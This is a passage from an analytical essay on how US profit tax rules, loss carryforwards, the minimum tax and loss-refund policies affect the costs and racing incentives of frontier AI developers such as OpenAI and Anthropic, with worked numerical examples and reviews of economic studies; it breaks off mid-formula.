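Suppose a developer has $40 billion of revenue and $30 billion of running costs, excluding equipment and share pay. Half of the running costs are for domestic research. At the start of the year, the developer buys $15 billion of equipment that will last five years. Employees receive shares worth $10 billion, which the accounts record at their earlier value of $4 billion. The developer has no foreign research, no debt and no losses from earlier years. The last two columns show the developer renting the equipment for $4 billion a year instead of buying it. Amounts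 are in billions of dollars.

| | Accounts, chips bought | Tax return, chips bought | Accounts, chips rented | Tax return, chips rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Running costs | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Equipment or rent | −3 | −15 | −4 | −4 |
| Share pay | −4 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Result | +3 | −15 | +2 | −4 |

The developer that buys its chips reports an operating profit of $3 billion and a tax loss of $15 billion. Of the $18 billion gap, $12 billion comes from equipment and will reverse over the next four years, when the developer still deducts $3 billion a year in its accounts but nothing on its tax return. The other $6 billion comes from the higher share price and won't reverse.

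Renting chips instead of buying them cuts the developer's tax loss to $4 billion, and that loss exists only because the share price rose. If the shares had stayed at their original value of $4 billion, the developer would have taxable income of $2 billion and owe $420 million. It stops owing tax once the vesting shares are worth $6 billion. Among the 706 large, profitable companies ITEP studied, early equipment deductions saved the most tax in 2025, at least $88 billion. Research deductions saved over $37 billion and stock options at least $22 billion, according to Money Talks News' *Your Tax Rate Is Higher Than Amazon’s*. But for a developer that rents its chips and has a soaring share price, share pay may reduce taxes much more than equipment deductions do.

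The research rule matters even more. Under the rule that applied from 2022, the developer could deduct only $1.5 billion of its $15 billion of research in the first year. If it bought its chips, it would still have a tax loss of $1.5 billion. If it rented them, it would have taxable income of $9.5 billion and owe about $2 billion, which is its whole operating profit. Deductions for research in earlier years would reduce this bill, but a fast-growing developer wouldn't have many of them. So the cash reading depends partly on a choice Congress made in 2025, and a later Congress could bring some developers' first tax bill forward without raising the tax rate.

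### The 15 percent minimum tax

Congress has already tried to deal with companies that report large profits and pay little tax. The corporate alternative minimum tax, part of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, charges 15 percent of a company's adjusted financial statement income (Holland & Knight, 2026), which is the net profit in its accounts after adjustments set by law. A covered company works out both this tax and its ordinary profit tax, then pays the higher amount. If the minimum tax is higher, the company can credit the difference against its ordinary profit tax in later years, so part of the minimum tax is ordinary tax paid early.

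The corporate alternative minimum tax covers a company only after its adjusted income has averaged more than $1 billion a year over three years, including any loss years. Once covered, the company can use earlier book losses to offset up to 80 percent of its adjusted income. Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Releases Additional Interim Guidance on the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* describes the rules for tracking these losses separately from ordinary tax losses.

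The minimum tax allows the faster equipment deduction from the tax return, but it counts share pay at the smaller cost shown in the accounts. In the example, the developer that buys its chips has adjusted income of minus $9 billion and owes no minimum tax. The one that rents has adjusted income of $2 billion and would owe $300 million if the tax covered it, or as little as $60 million if it also had enough earlier book losses. Amazon is far above the threshold for the minimum tax, yet it reported current federal income tax of only about 1 percent of its US profits for 2025. Its equipment deductions are probably a large part of the reason.

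The IRS has since weakened the minimum tax for companies that do research. After the 2025 law, companies could deduct new research immediately, along with what remained of their research costs from 2022 to 2024. The older deductions lowered their ordinary tax but not their minimum tax, because their financial accounts had already counted those costs. According to Bloomberg Government's *Who Won Gold with the Latest CAMT Guidance from Treasury?*, many covered companies found that their minimum tax now exceeded their ordinary tax and considered giving up the immediate deduction. Trade groups asked for relief, and in February 2026 the IRS let companies subtract the older research deductions from their minimum-tax income too, according to EY (2026).

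Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to owe the minimum tax soon. Anthropic's operating losses for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 total about $9.3 billion. To bring its average for 2025 to 2027 above $1 billion, it would have to earn more than $12 billion over the last quarter of 2026 and all of 2027, and even then the tax would start only in 2028. Interest on its savings makes this easier, while the share expense from its listing makes it harder. The loss from the note revaluation could delay the tax further. That loss doesn't reduce ordinary profit tax, but the minimum tax starts from the net result in the accounts, so the loss may count there unless Treasury's detailed rules exclude it. If it does count, Anthropic would probably stay outside the minimum tax until 2030, the first year for which the three-year average leaves out 2026.

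OpenAI is further from owing the minimum tax. It lost about $35 billion on operations in the first nine months of 2026 and doesn't expect to break even before 2029 or 2030, so its three-year average income will probably stay below the tax's threshold until the 2030s.

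## How past losses are carried forward against later profit

A developer that loses money gets no refund from the US government, but it can deduct the loss from taxable income in a later year, which is called a loss carryforward. Alder, the invented developer, built up $220 million of tax losses in its first four years and deducted them in years 5 and 6. A developer with carryforwards can earn large profits and still pay little tax for a while. How long depends on the size of the old losses, yearly limits, and whether the company has changed hands.

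### The rules in section 172

Section 172 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Net operating loss deduction*, allows a company to carry a loss from 2018 or later forward to any future year. Older losses expire after 20 years. The government pays no interest on unused losses.

In any one year, losses from 2018 or later can offset at most 80 percent of the income that remains after the company's other deductions. At the 21 percent rate, the company therefore pays at least 4.2 percent of that income in tax, however large its old losses are. Before Congress changed the rules in 2017, a company could use old losses to reduce its taxable income to zero, according to KPMG's *Does NOL Stand for Net Operating Loss or Non Obstante Lamentum?* (2018).

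The 80 percent limit brings Alder's first tax bill forward from year 6 to year 5. In year 5 it has income of $170 million. Old losses can offset only $136 million of that, so it owes $7.1 million. It deducts its last $84 million of losses in year 6 and owes $49.6 million. Its total tax is still $56.7 million.

Companies generally can't carry a loss back to reclaim tax they paid in earlier years. Farms and some insurers still can, and in 2020 Congress temporarily let almost every company carry losses from 2018 to 2020 back five years. Restoring carrybacks would help a developer that turns profitable and then slips back into losses, as the analyst Jay Goldberg thought Anthropic might, but not one that has never paid profit tax. If a developer with no earlier losses makes $10 billion one year and loses $10 billion the next, it pays $2.1 billion in tax for the first year despite making no net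 profit over the two years. Without carrybacks, it can recover that money only by deducting the loss from a later profit.

### What $100 billion of old losses is worth

Suppose a developer has $100 billion of old losses and starts to earn $50 billion a year, after all its other deductions, in year 5. At a 21 percent tax rate, it would owe $10.5 billion a year if it had no old losses. Instead, it deducts $40 billion of them in year 5 and pays $2.1 billion in tax on the remaining $10 billion. It does the same in year 6. In year 7 it has only $20 billion of old losses left to deduct, so it pays tax on $30 billion.

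| Year | Income before old losses | Old losses deducted | Taxable income | Tax | Tax saved | Value today of the tax saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 50 | 10.5 | 21.0 | 12.1 |

The losses cover two and a half years of full deductions and save $21 billion in tax, which is 21 percent of $100 billion. The last column shows what an investor would pay now for those savings if she wanted a 10 percent annual return. She divides each saving by 1.1 once for every year of waiting, so the $8.4 billion in year 5 is worth $8.4 billion ÷ 1.1⁵, or $5.2 billion. The three savings are together worth about $12.1 billion, or 58 cents for each dollar of tax saved.

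Almost all of the lost value comes from the wait until year 5, and very little from the 80 percent limit. Without the limit, the developer would deduct $50 billion in each of years 5 and 6, and the savings would be worth $12.4 billion today, only $0.3 billion more. The discount rate matters much more. With the limit, the savings are worth $15.8 billion at a 5 percent discount rate and $9.4 billion at 15 percent.

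These figures assume that the developer eventually earns the profit. If the chance of that is only 60 percent, and the 10 percent discount rate accounts only for the delay, the expected value of the savings drops to about $7.3 billion.

### Higher tax rates make old losses more valuable

Suppose Congress announces a surtax of 21 percentage points, starting in year 5, and lets companies deduct old losses from the income it covers. The combined rate is 42 percent, so the same $100 billion of losses saves $42 billion instead of $21 billion, worth $24.2 billion today instead of $12.1 billion. The surtax still leaves the developer worse off, because it takes $10.5 billion a year once the old losses run out. But in years 5 to 7 it collects only $10.5 billion in total, compared with $31.5 billion if Congress didn't allow the deduction against the surtax.

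A surtax that starts above a threshold can miss the early profits altogether. If the 21-point surtax covered only taxable income above $30 billion a year, a developer earning $50 billion a year with no past losses to deduct would owe $4.2 billion a year in surtax. After deducting its old losses, the developer in the example has taxable income of $10 billion, $10 billion and $30 billion, so it owes no surtax until year 8. A government that wants a surtax to apply to a winner's first big profits therefore has to decide how to treat its earlier losses.

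The developer can't save its old losses for the years with the highest rate, because Section 172 requires a company to apply a loss to the earliest year that has income for it to offset. If the surtax began only in year 8, the old losses would already be used up. A developer that expected the surtax could deduct some of its costs more slowly, for example by choosing to spread research costs over 60 months, so that more of the deductions fall in the higher-rate years.

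### The limit after a change of ownership

Without further rules, a profitable company could buy a failing one just to deduct its losses. Section 382 of the tax code discourages this by limiting the use of old losses after an ownership change. This happens when shareholders who each own at least 5 percent raise their combined stake by more than 50 percentage points, usually within three years. The law treats small shareholders as groups, so selling shares to the public can also count toward the change.

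After a change, the company can use its earlier losses only up to a yearly cap:

yearly cap = value of the company's shares just before the change × long-term tax-exempt rate

The Internal Revenue Service publishes the rate every month, based on government bond yields. At a value of $1 trillion and a rate of 3.5 percent, the cap is $35 billion a year. If the developer in the example changed owners at that value just before year 5, it would deduct $35 billion in each of the first two years and $30 billion in the third. Using the losses would take three years instead of two and a half, and the savings would be worth about $11.9 billion instead of $12.1 billion. At a value of $100 billion, the cap would be $3.5 billion a year, and the developer would need 29 years to use the same losses.

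High valuations therefore raise the cap, and so does time before the company turns a profit, because a company can add any unused part to the next year's cap. If a developer changes hands at $1 trillion four years before it turns profitable, it enters its first profitable year with $140 billion of unused cap, on top of that year's $35 billion. The cap would then not restrict the use of $100 billion of past losses.

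Early ownership changes can be more troublesome. If ownership changes when a company is worth $20 billion, the company can use at most $700 million a year of the losses it has at that point. The cap on those losses remains even if the company is later worth a hundred times as much. Fast-growing developers usually make most of their losses later, at higher valuations, so the cap may not cost them much.

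Anthropic's listing was probably too small to cause an ownership change on its own. The company sold about 956 million new shares and its co-founders sold another 24 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Together with the private placement, these made up about a tenth of its shares. But the test adds up changes in ownership over three years, and in that time Anthropic also raised very large funding rounds and issued notes that investors could convert into shares.

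The founders' continued control wouldn't prevent an ownership change under Section 382, which measures ownership by the value of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, with 50.1 percent of the votes and no economic rights. Because that share has no claim on profits, it would add almost nothing to the founders' measured ownership.

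If the listing completed an ownership change, the cap would hardly matter to Anthropic. Its issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, which gives a cap of roughly $38.5 billion a year, about three times its operating losses from the start of 2023 to September 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a higher valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives about $2 trillion after a day of trading. Using either figure would overstate the cap, because both include shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet.

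### Developers that fail or sell themselves

If a developer shuts down, its unused losses disappear. Its shareholders can claim a capital loss on their shares but can't use the company's losses. A developer that survives bankruptcy under new owners may keep some of its losses, though it usually has to reduce them by the amount of debt its lenders forgave.

When a larger company takes over a developer, the tax treatment of the developer's past losses depends on how the deal is structured. If the buyer acquires the shares, the losses stay with the developer, and the combined group can usually deduct them up to the section 382 cap. A tax-free merger passes the losses to the buyer, with the same cap. The cap generally drops to zero if the new owner doesn't keep the old business going for at least two years. If the buyer takes only the models, chips and other assets, the losses stay with the seller,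 which can deduct them from its gain on the sale.

AI companies have also taken over a rival's staff without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that built its own large models, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. In a deal like this, the startup keeps its past losses and can deduct them from the license fee, but may never earn enough afterwards to use the rest.

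The cap is tightest for a developer that is close to failing. Suppose such a developer has lost $30 billion and a rival buys its shares for $5 billion. The cap would let the buyer use $175 million of the losses a year, so using them all would take 171 years. The losses could save $6.3 billion in tax if used in full, but the cap limits the saving to about $37 million a year, which is worth less than $400 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. A developer worth $1 trillion with the same losses could use them all in the first year it had $37.5 billion of income.

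### What the accounts show

Companies list carryforwards in the income-tax note of their accounts. They also record the tax they expect to save as a deferred tax asset, without discounting it for the delay, so $100 billion of federal losses appears as a $21 billion asset. Accounting rules require a company to subtract a valuation allowance for any part of the asset it will more likely than not fail to use. A company with a long record of losses often subtracts the whole amount. The allowance doesn't affect its tax return, and it can still deduct all its losses if it later earns enough profit.

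Uber shows how late a company can recognize these savings in its accounts. It had roughly $30 billion of operating losses before its first full-year operating profit, in 2023. It kept a valuation allowance against its US tax assets until the last quarter of 2024, when it released much of the allowance and recorded a tax benefit of $6.4 billion, about two-thirds of its $9.9 billion net profit for the year. The benefit reflected Uber's new expectation that it would earn enough profit to use deductions it had built up over many years, including some that didn't come from old losses. It was not a cash payment. An AI developer could likewise report a sudden jump in profit just because its accountants have become more confident about its future.

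The income-tax note in Anthropic's registration statement should give its carryforwards and valuation allowance. Financial Express and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* report the company's operating losses but not these figures. The operating losses give a rough idea of the scale. Anthropic lost $551 million in 2023, and its losses from then until September 2026 come to about $12.9 billion. If its tax losses were the same size, which they may well not be, they would save it $2.7 billion in tax, a small amount for a company with over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. One year with $20 billion of income would use up the losses and still leave a tax bill of about $1.5 billion.

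OpenAI's losses are several times larger, but some of them may not belong to OpenAI for tax purposes. Until it restructured in October 2025, its business sat in a limited liability company in which Microsoft and other investors held interests. US law by default treats a company of this kind with several owners as a partnership, which pays no tax on its profits. Its owners instead report their shares of its income and losses on their own returns. If OpenAI's business was taxed this way, OpenAI cannot carry forward the investors' shares of the losses. Investors with other profits may already have deducted their shares, perhaps in the year the losses arose.

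The leaked accounts are consistent with this but don't prove it. Zitron reports that they attribute $3.74 billion of OpenAI's $8.84 billion net loss for 2024, or about 42 percent, to "noncontrolling members capital", where "members" means the owners of a limited liability company. However, accounts can divide a loss among owners differently from tax returns, which are confidential, and OpenAI hasn't published an income-tax note.

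OpenAI had operating losses of $8.78 billion in 2024 and about $17 billion in 2025 before the restructuring, assuming the 2025 losses were spread evenly over the year. So around $26 billion of its roughly $65 billion of losses since the start of 2024 is in doubt. At a 21 percent tax rate, about $5.5 billion of tax is at stake. The losses since the restructuring probably belong to the new corporation. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, they alone would pass $100 billion before the end of 2027, which makes the $100 billion example realistic.

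More information may become public if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, as it hopes to. OpenAI filed for a share sale on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook (2026).

### How many losses companies ever use

Many companies never get the full value of their tax losses. In *Partial Loss Refundability* (2006), Michael Cooper and Matthew Knittel, economists at the US Treasury, tracked losses through corporate tax returns from the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies used roughly half of the losses as carryforwards within about ten years. Another quarter or slightly more was never used, often because the company had closed, and companies were still carrying forward much of the rest after a decade.

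The rules have since changed. Losses no longer expire, so a company that takes 25 years to become profitable can still use them. But the 80 percent limit slows their use, and most companies can no longer get a quick refund by carrying a loss back. The federal tax rate for large companies was also 35 percent then, so each unused dollar of losses cost them more than it would now.

An average across all US companies is a poor forecast for a few frontier developers. If three developers each lose $100 billion and two close, the third may use all of its losses within a few years, but two-thirds of the combined losses will never reduce anyone's profit tax. If all three survive and make money, they may eventually use all of their losses. Investors can't know which developer will use its losses, so the $12.1 billion in the example is an upper estimate for each developer unless its later profit is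 certain.

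## How the timing of tax relief changes one developer's spending

A developer that owes no profit tax this year usually gets no tax relief this year for its spending either. The government will eventually take a share of the profit if a training run succeeds, but the owners bear the whole cost if it fails and the company never makes a profit. Delaying relief until the company is profitable therefore makes risky spending less attractive, years before any tax is due.

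Suppose a single developer with no rivals can spend $100 on a training run that has a 25 percent chance of bringing in $500 and otherwise brings in nothing. The $500 is already discounted for the wait. The run brings in $125 on average, so without tax the expected gain is $25.

### When the government pays its share of the cost

Immediate relief means the developer gets the tax value of a cost in the year it arises, through a refund or a deduction from other profits. With this relief and a 21 percent tax, the government bears $21 of the $100 and the developer risks $79. If the run succeeds, the developer pays $105 in tax on the $500 and keeps $395. Its expected gain is a quarter of $395, minus $79, or $19.75.

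If C is the cost, R the revenue from success, p the chance of success and t the tax rate, the expected gain after tax is

(1 − t)(pR − C)

The second bracket is the expected gain without tax, so a tax at any rate below 100 percent doesn't change whether a project is worth doing. The government is in effect a silent partner who puts up 21 percent of the money and takes 21 percent of the proceeds. The American economist E. Cary Brown showed this in 1948.

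The developer can offset the effect of the tax by making the project bigger. If it spends $126.58, tax relief reduces its own outlay to $100. If the project succeeds, it brings in a proportionally larger $632.91, of which the developer keeps $500 after tax. This is the same bet it had before the tax. It only works if a larger project brings in proportionally more, which may not be true of training runs.

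In a related argument from 1944, Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave held that investors who dislike risk may respond to a higher tax by taking more risk if the government absorbs part of every loss. *Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Langenmayr and Lester, 2018) applies this to companies. In their model, a higher tax rate with full loss relief leads a cautious company to take more risk, but doesn't change how much risk a company takes if it cares only about its expected gain.

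### When relief comes only after success

Now suppose the developer can deduct the $100 only if the run succeeds. If it succeeds, the developer pays 21 percent of its $400 profit, or $84, and keeps $416. If it fails, the developer loses the full $100. The expected gain is a quarter of $416, minus $100, which is $4. That is $15.75 less than with immediate relief, because the developer has a 75 percent chance of losing $21 of relief.

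At a tax rate of 35 percent, the developer keeps $360 if it succeeds, and the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $10. A developer that cared only about money would cancel the run, although the run was worth doing before tax. The expected gain falls to zero at a rate of 25 percent.

A safe project does much better under the same rules. If the developer could spend $100 on something certain to bring in $125, it would pay $5.25 in tax and keep a gain of $19.75. The training run has the same expected gain before tax, but the safe project is worth almost five times as much after tax because it never produces a loss for the developer to deduct.

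The tax matters much less to a developer when the potential prize is very large. If success brought in $2,000 instead of $500, the expected gain would be $400 before tax and about $300 after it, even if the developer received tax relief only if it succeeded. It would go ahead either way. But it also has to choose the size of the run, and the last $100 it spends may add little to its chance of success, so a profit tax is more likely to cut that spending than to stop the run.

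### What a carryforward adds

A loss carryforward is worth more than no relief and less than immediate relief. In the earlier example of $100 billion in old losses, each dollar of tax saved was worth about 58 cents today if later profit was certain, or about 35 cents if its chance was 60 percent. With v as this value, the expected gain from the $100 run is

25 − t(125 − 100v)

| Relief for the $100 | Value today of $1 of relief | Expected gain at 21% | Expected gain at 35% | Tax rate at which the gain disappears |
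|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $1.00 | $19.75 | $16.25 | 100% |
| Carried forward, later profit certain | $0.58 | $10.93 | $1.55 | 37% |
| Carried forward, 60% chance of later profit | $0.35 | $6.10 | −$6.50 | 28% |
| Only if this run succeeds | $0.25 | $4.00 | −$10.00 | 25% |
| None | $0 | −$1.25 | −$18.75 | 20% |

The carryforward rows assume that the company can deduct the $100 from any later profit, including profit from other models, so it can still get some tax relief for a failed run.

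A carryforward delays the tax relief, but the tax still lowers the expected gain from a run the developer is considering today, and by more than a tax with immediate refunds would. On this model, the incentive reading is wrong as long as the developer takes later taxes into account. If it ignores both the later tax and the later relief, it expects the full $25 gain and acts as if there were no tax.

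### Rivals that can deduct at once

Google, Meta and Microsoft can get relief in the same year by deducting much of their AI spending from their other profits. The $100 run puts $79 of Google's own money at risk, while OpenAI would put up the full $100 and get a deduction it may not use until the 2030s.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported an operating profit of about $129 billion for 2025 and capital spending of about $91 billion. Meta reported an operating profit of about $83 billion and capital spending of about $72 billion. These are worldwide, company-wide figures, so they give only a rough idea of how much US income each company has left to deduct AI costs from.

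Even these companies could run out of taxable income, since both planned to invest much more in 2026. Once deductions have used up a company's taxable income, the next dollar it spends on AI adds to a carryforward, as it does at OpenAI. Meta may be closer to this point than Alphabet, judging by the effective federal tax rates Ramzanali cites, 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet. But however low its effective rate, a company with any ordinary taxable income left generally still saves 21 cents on the next dollar it deducts, unless the 15 percent minimum tax applies.

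SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may also be able to deduct AI losses immediately. An American parent company can file a joint tax return with subsidiaries that it owns at least 80 percent of. This would let xAI's current losses offset SpaceX's profits from rockets and satellite internet, if any profits remain after SpaceX's own deductions. Losses from before xAI joined the group face separate limits.

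The same tax therefore affects competing developers differently. At 21 percent, Google's expected gain from the run is $19.75, while an independent developer with a carryforward expects only about $6 to $11. At 35 percent, Google's expected gain is $16.25, while the independent developer would either barely break even or expect a loss. A higher rate could discourage OpenAI without changing Google's plans. Whether the race would slow down overall depends on how each company responds to the other.

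Google can lose this advantage if the government announces a tax increase in advance. Suppose the rate will rise from 21 to 42 percent before the proceeds from the run arrive. Google deducts the $100 now at 21 percent and later pays 42 percent on the proceeds, so it expects to lose $6.50. An independent developer that is certain of later profit carries the cost forward and deducts it at 42 percent, so it expects to lose only $3.14. With a 60 percent chance of profit, it would expect to lose $12.80, more than Google. Even with later profit certain, it would expect to lose $15.32 if the government didn't allow old losses to be deducted against the extra tax.

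### Deductions that bring cash now

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) has some of the best evidence on whether companies really count later tax relief at 58 cents, 35 cents or nothing. It uses tax data on more than 120,000 companies to study "bonus depreciation", a US policy that let companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the year they bought it.

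The policy changed the timing of companies' deductions but not the total. For example, a company buying $1 million of computers could normally deduct $200,000 in the first year. With a 50 percent bonus, it could deduct $600,000. At the 35 percent tax rate of the time, this cut its first-year tax by $140,000 but left smaller deductions for later years. At a 7 percent discount rate, deducting the cost earlier was worth only $20,000, or 2 percent of the price.

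The policy helped most in industries that buy long-lived equipment, because their deductions would otherwise have come latest. Zwick and Mahon compared these industries with others that buy shorter-lived equipment. Although the benefit was small, they found that investment in eligible equipment rose by 10.4 percent relative to ineligible investment from 2001 to 2004, and by 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010.

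Almost all the companies that responded could use the deduction immediately. Among companies with taxable income, each extra cent of deductions (in present value) per dollar of equipment was associated with about 3.8 percent more investment. Among companies without taxable income, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Losses carried forward from earlier years also weakened the response. Among taxable companies, the effect was 2 percent for those with large carryforwards and 5.7 percent for those with small ones.

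The study finds the difference in behavior even between companies within $50,000 of zero taxable income, on either side, which makes it less likely that those without taxable income simply had worse prospects. It also finds the same pattern under another rule, which lets smaller companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately up to a fixed limit. Many taxable companies invested almost exactly up to the limit, but companies without taxable income did not cluster there.

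In AI, the result probably applies best to the profitable cloud suppliers that own many of the chips. It also suggests that a loss-making developer will give little weight to a deduction it can't yet use. In the $100 example, the developer would then value a carryforward at closer to zero, and the tax would look harsher.

However, the same finding could support the incentive reading. Managers who ignore tax savings five years away may also ignore tax bills five years away. The study didn't test this, because bonus depreciation changed when firms could take deductions but left the tax rate on later profit the same. Managers are also much less likely to overlook a tax that takes a further fifth of a very large prize than a benefit worth 2 percent of the price of a computer.

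A shortage of cash seems to explain part of the result. Companies with little cash responded more than twice as strongly as those with a lot, and small companies responded about twice as strongly as big ones. Anthropic holds enough cash to think about taxes years ahead, while OpenAI is using up its money quickly and has more reason to care about immediate tax relief.

### Tax rates, loss rules and risk

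Two other studies look at whether taxes make companies more cautious. Both measure risk by how much a company's earnings vary, which doesn't directly measure the danger an AI model poses to the public. A developer could, for example, make its earnings steadier by testing less and releasing sooner.

In *Sharing Risk with the Government* (2017), Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo examined 113 changes in US state corporate tax rates between 1990 and 2011, 40 of them increases. They compared listed companies in a state that changed its rate with companies in the same industry in states that didn't. After the average increase of 1.36 percentage points, earnings varied 2.6 percent less over the next three years and 4.8 percent less over six years.

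Loss rules mattered in the way the $100 example predicts. In states with little loss relief, a one-point tax increase reduced the variation in companies' return on assets by 2.6 percent. In states with more generous relief, the reduction was 1 percent and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on only one of the study's two measures of risk, so the evidence that loss rules matter is only suggestive.

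However, the tax increases did not change how much companies spent on research or equipment. Companies reduced risk mainly by shortening their operating cycle, the time between paying for inputs and getting cash from customers. There is weaker evidence that they also chose safer research projects. Ljungqvist and colleagues point out that the tax changes were small and that larger ones might affect long-term investment.

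These results are a poor guide to how far a 20-point surtax would cut spending on AI, but they suggest that a tax could change the kind of work a developer does before it changes the amount. A developer might favor a modest upgrade with known customers over an expensive attempt at a breakthrough, which could ease the race. It might also shorten its operating cycle by releasing models sooner after training them, which would make the race worse.

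Langenmayr and Lester studied loss rules more directly, using data on listed companies in the United States and 16 Western European countries from 1998 to 2009. Companies that could carry losses back one more year took 11.6 percent more risk. An extra year of carrying losses forward was associated with only 2.4 percent more risk, and this result disappeared when the study controlled for more differences between countries. Langenmayr and Lester attribute the gap to timing, because a carryback brings cash immediately, while a carryforward pays off only if the company later earns a profit.

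Countries differ in many ways besides their loss rules, so a rule change within one country is more convincing evidence than a comparison between countries. In 2011, Spain limited loss deductions to 75 percent of taxable income for companies with revenue above €20 million. Companies just above the threshold then took significantly less risk than companies just below it. The United States has a similar limit of 80 percent. But the main comparison covers only companies with revenue within about €140,000 of the Spanish threshold, and none of them was anything like OpenAI.

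The same study tested the effect of tax rates. Among companies likely to get immediate relief for a loss, a rate three percentage points higher was associated with 13.9 percent more risk-taking, consistent with Domar and Musgrave's argument. Among companies unlikely to get relief soon, the rate made little difference, although in theory a higher rate would reduce risk-taking. If this carries over to AI, a higher rate could lead Google to take more financial risk, and it could restrain OpenAI less than the $100 example implies.

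Loss rules may also matter less where companies don't trust the government to keep its promises. Osswald and Sureth-Sloane (2018), in *Do country risk factors attenuate the effect of taxes on corporate risk-taking?*, find that loss rules and changes in tax rates have no effect on risk-taking in countries with high political or budget risk. The United States may not be such a country, but a developer that expects tax policy to change several times before 2030 has a similar reason to discount the relief it's due.

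Discouraging financial risk isn't always harmful. A company's owners can lose no more than they invested, so if a venture fails with large debts, its lenders bear part of the loss. This can tempt owners to gamble. Niemann and Ewert (2012), in *Limited Liability, Asymmetric Taxation, and Risk Taking*, show in a model that limits on loss relief counteract this temptation. A similar argument might apply to AI developers whose failures would harm the public, but a profit tax treats a dangerous project the same as one that is only expensive.

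### Norway's refund for oil exploration

Norway has tried paying companies with no profits the tax value of their losses. Oil companies there pay a combined rate of 78 percent through the ordinary company tax and a special petroleum tax. Oil exploration is somewhat like a training run, since a company spends heavily on a well and may find nothing.

Established oil companies could always deduct the cost of a dry well from income from other fields, much as Google deducts AI spending from advertising profits. Newcomers had no such income. From 2005, Norway let them claim 78 percent of their exploration costs from the government the following year. They could instead carry the costs forward with interest, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Measures to increase exploration*.

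If the $100 training run were a Norwegian exploration well, a 78 percent tax with a full refund would leave an expected gain of $5.50. If relief came only after success, the company would expect to lose $53. A refund matters far more at Norway's rate than at 21 percent, so even a strong effect in Norway would suggest only a modest one under the current American tax.

Companies began 12 exploration wells in 2005 and 65 in 2009. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration on the NCS* attributes the increase after 2006 to both policy changes and rising prices. More companies, and more kinds of company, also entered the industry. The directorate's *Player picture in the exploration phase* attributes this partly to the refund and partly to two reforms, in 2000 and 2003, that opened the industry to newcomers. These figures alone don't show how many of the extra wells the refund caused.

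Researchers have disagreed about whether Norway gained from the refund. Upstream's *Study casts doubt on benefit of Norway's exploration tax scheme* (2020) reports on a draft study that questioned the policy, and on critics who disputed the study's methods. Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm, found that new entrants helped discover much of the oil and gas found between 2005 and 2017, according to Upstream's *Critics hit out at new report into tax refund* (2020). The study's researchers replied in Upstream's *Critics misunderstand design of study on Norway refund policy for explorers* (2020) that critics had misunderstood its design, and that their draft suggests the refund removed a distortion in the tax system. This fits the theory, but a tax can treat newcomers and established companies equally without making the country richer.

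Norway has since extended the idea beyond exploration. Since 2022, companies have deducted investments immediately when calculating the special tax, now 71.8 percent, and the government pays out the special-tax value of their losses the following year. *The petroleum tax system*, on the government-run website Norwegian Petroleum, describes the aim as neutrality, meaning that a project that is profitable before tax is also profitable after it. Companies receive the remaining 6.2 points of relief only once they have taxable income, according to the Norwegian Government's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system*. If a company would never have such income after a $100 well failed, losing those 6.2 points would cut the well's expected gain from $5.50 to $0.85.

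A refund on Norway's model would put OpenAI in nearly the same tax position as Google, but it would also pay OpenAI to keep losing money. If OpenAI's tax losses equaled its operating losses, a 21 percent refund would have been worth about $4.4 billion for 2025 and $7.4 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A government trying to slow the race would be sending cash to one of the main competitors while it was losing money.

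## How a tax on the winner's profit changes spending in a race

When two developers race, part of each one's spending only cancels out the other's. If both double their spending, they may both get better models, but neither becomes more likely to win. A tax that made both spend less would leave their chances of winning unchanged. Whether a profit tax reduces spending depends on when developers can deduct their costs, as it does for a single developer, and on what the winner gains besides profit.

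### A contest between two developers

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has an equally capable rival called Birch, and only one of them will end up with a profitable business. The prize is the winner's future profit, which is worth $100 today before subtracting what the winner spent on the race. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending, so if Alder spends $30 and Birch spends $20, Alder has a 60 percent chance. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. The numbers here are only illustrative.

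Without a tax, each developer spends $25. At that level, another dollar from Alder raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth a dollar, so Alder has no reason to spend more. If both spent only $10, an extra dollar would raise either developer's chance by more than two percentage points, so both would want to spend more. Yet both would be better off staying at $10, since each would still have an even chance of winning. But holding back is too risky for either developer unless it trusts the other to do the same.

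If V is the prize and N the number of developers, each spends

V(N − 1)/N²

With three developers, each spends about $22, but their combined spending rises from $50 to $67.

In this contest, one developer always wins, however little they all spend, so all of their spending goes toward beating each other. In reality, some of the money pays for progress that a developer would want even without rivals, so a tax that cut spending would also delay some of that progress.

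### When only the winner can deduct its costs

Now suppose the government taxes profit at 50 percent. If both developers get immediate relief for their costs, each still spends $25, because the tax halves both the prize and the after-tax cost of each dollar they spend, just as it does for a developer with no rivals. If neither can ever deduct its costs, the tax halves only the prize, so each spends $12.50.

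American law is somewhere in between. The winner can deduct its old losses from its later profit, while a loser that never makes a profit gets nothing for them. With t as the tax rate, d as the value today of a dollar of relief that comes with the prize, x as Alder's spending and y as Birch's, Alder's expected gain is

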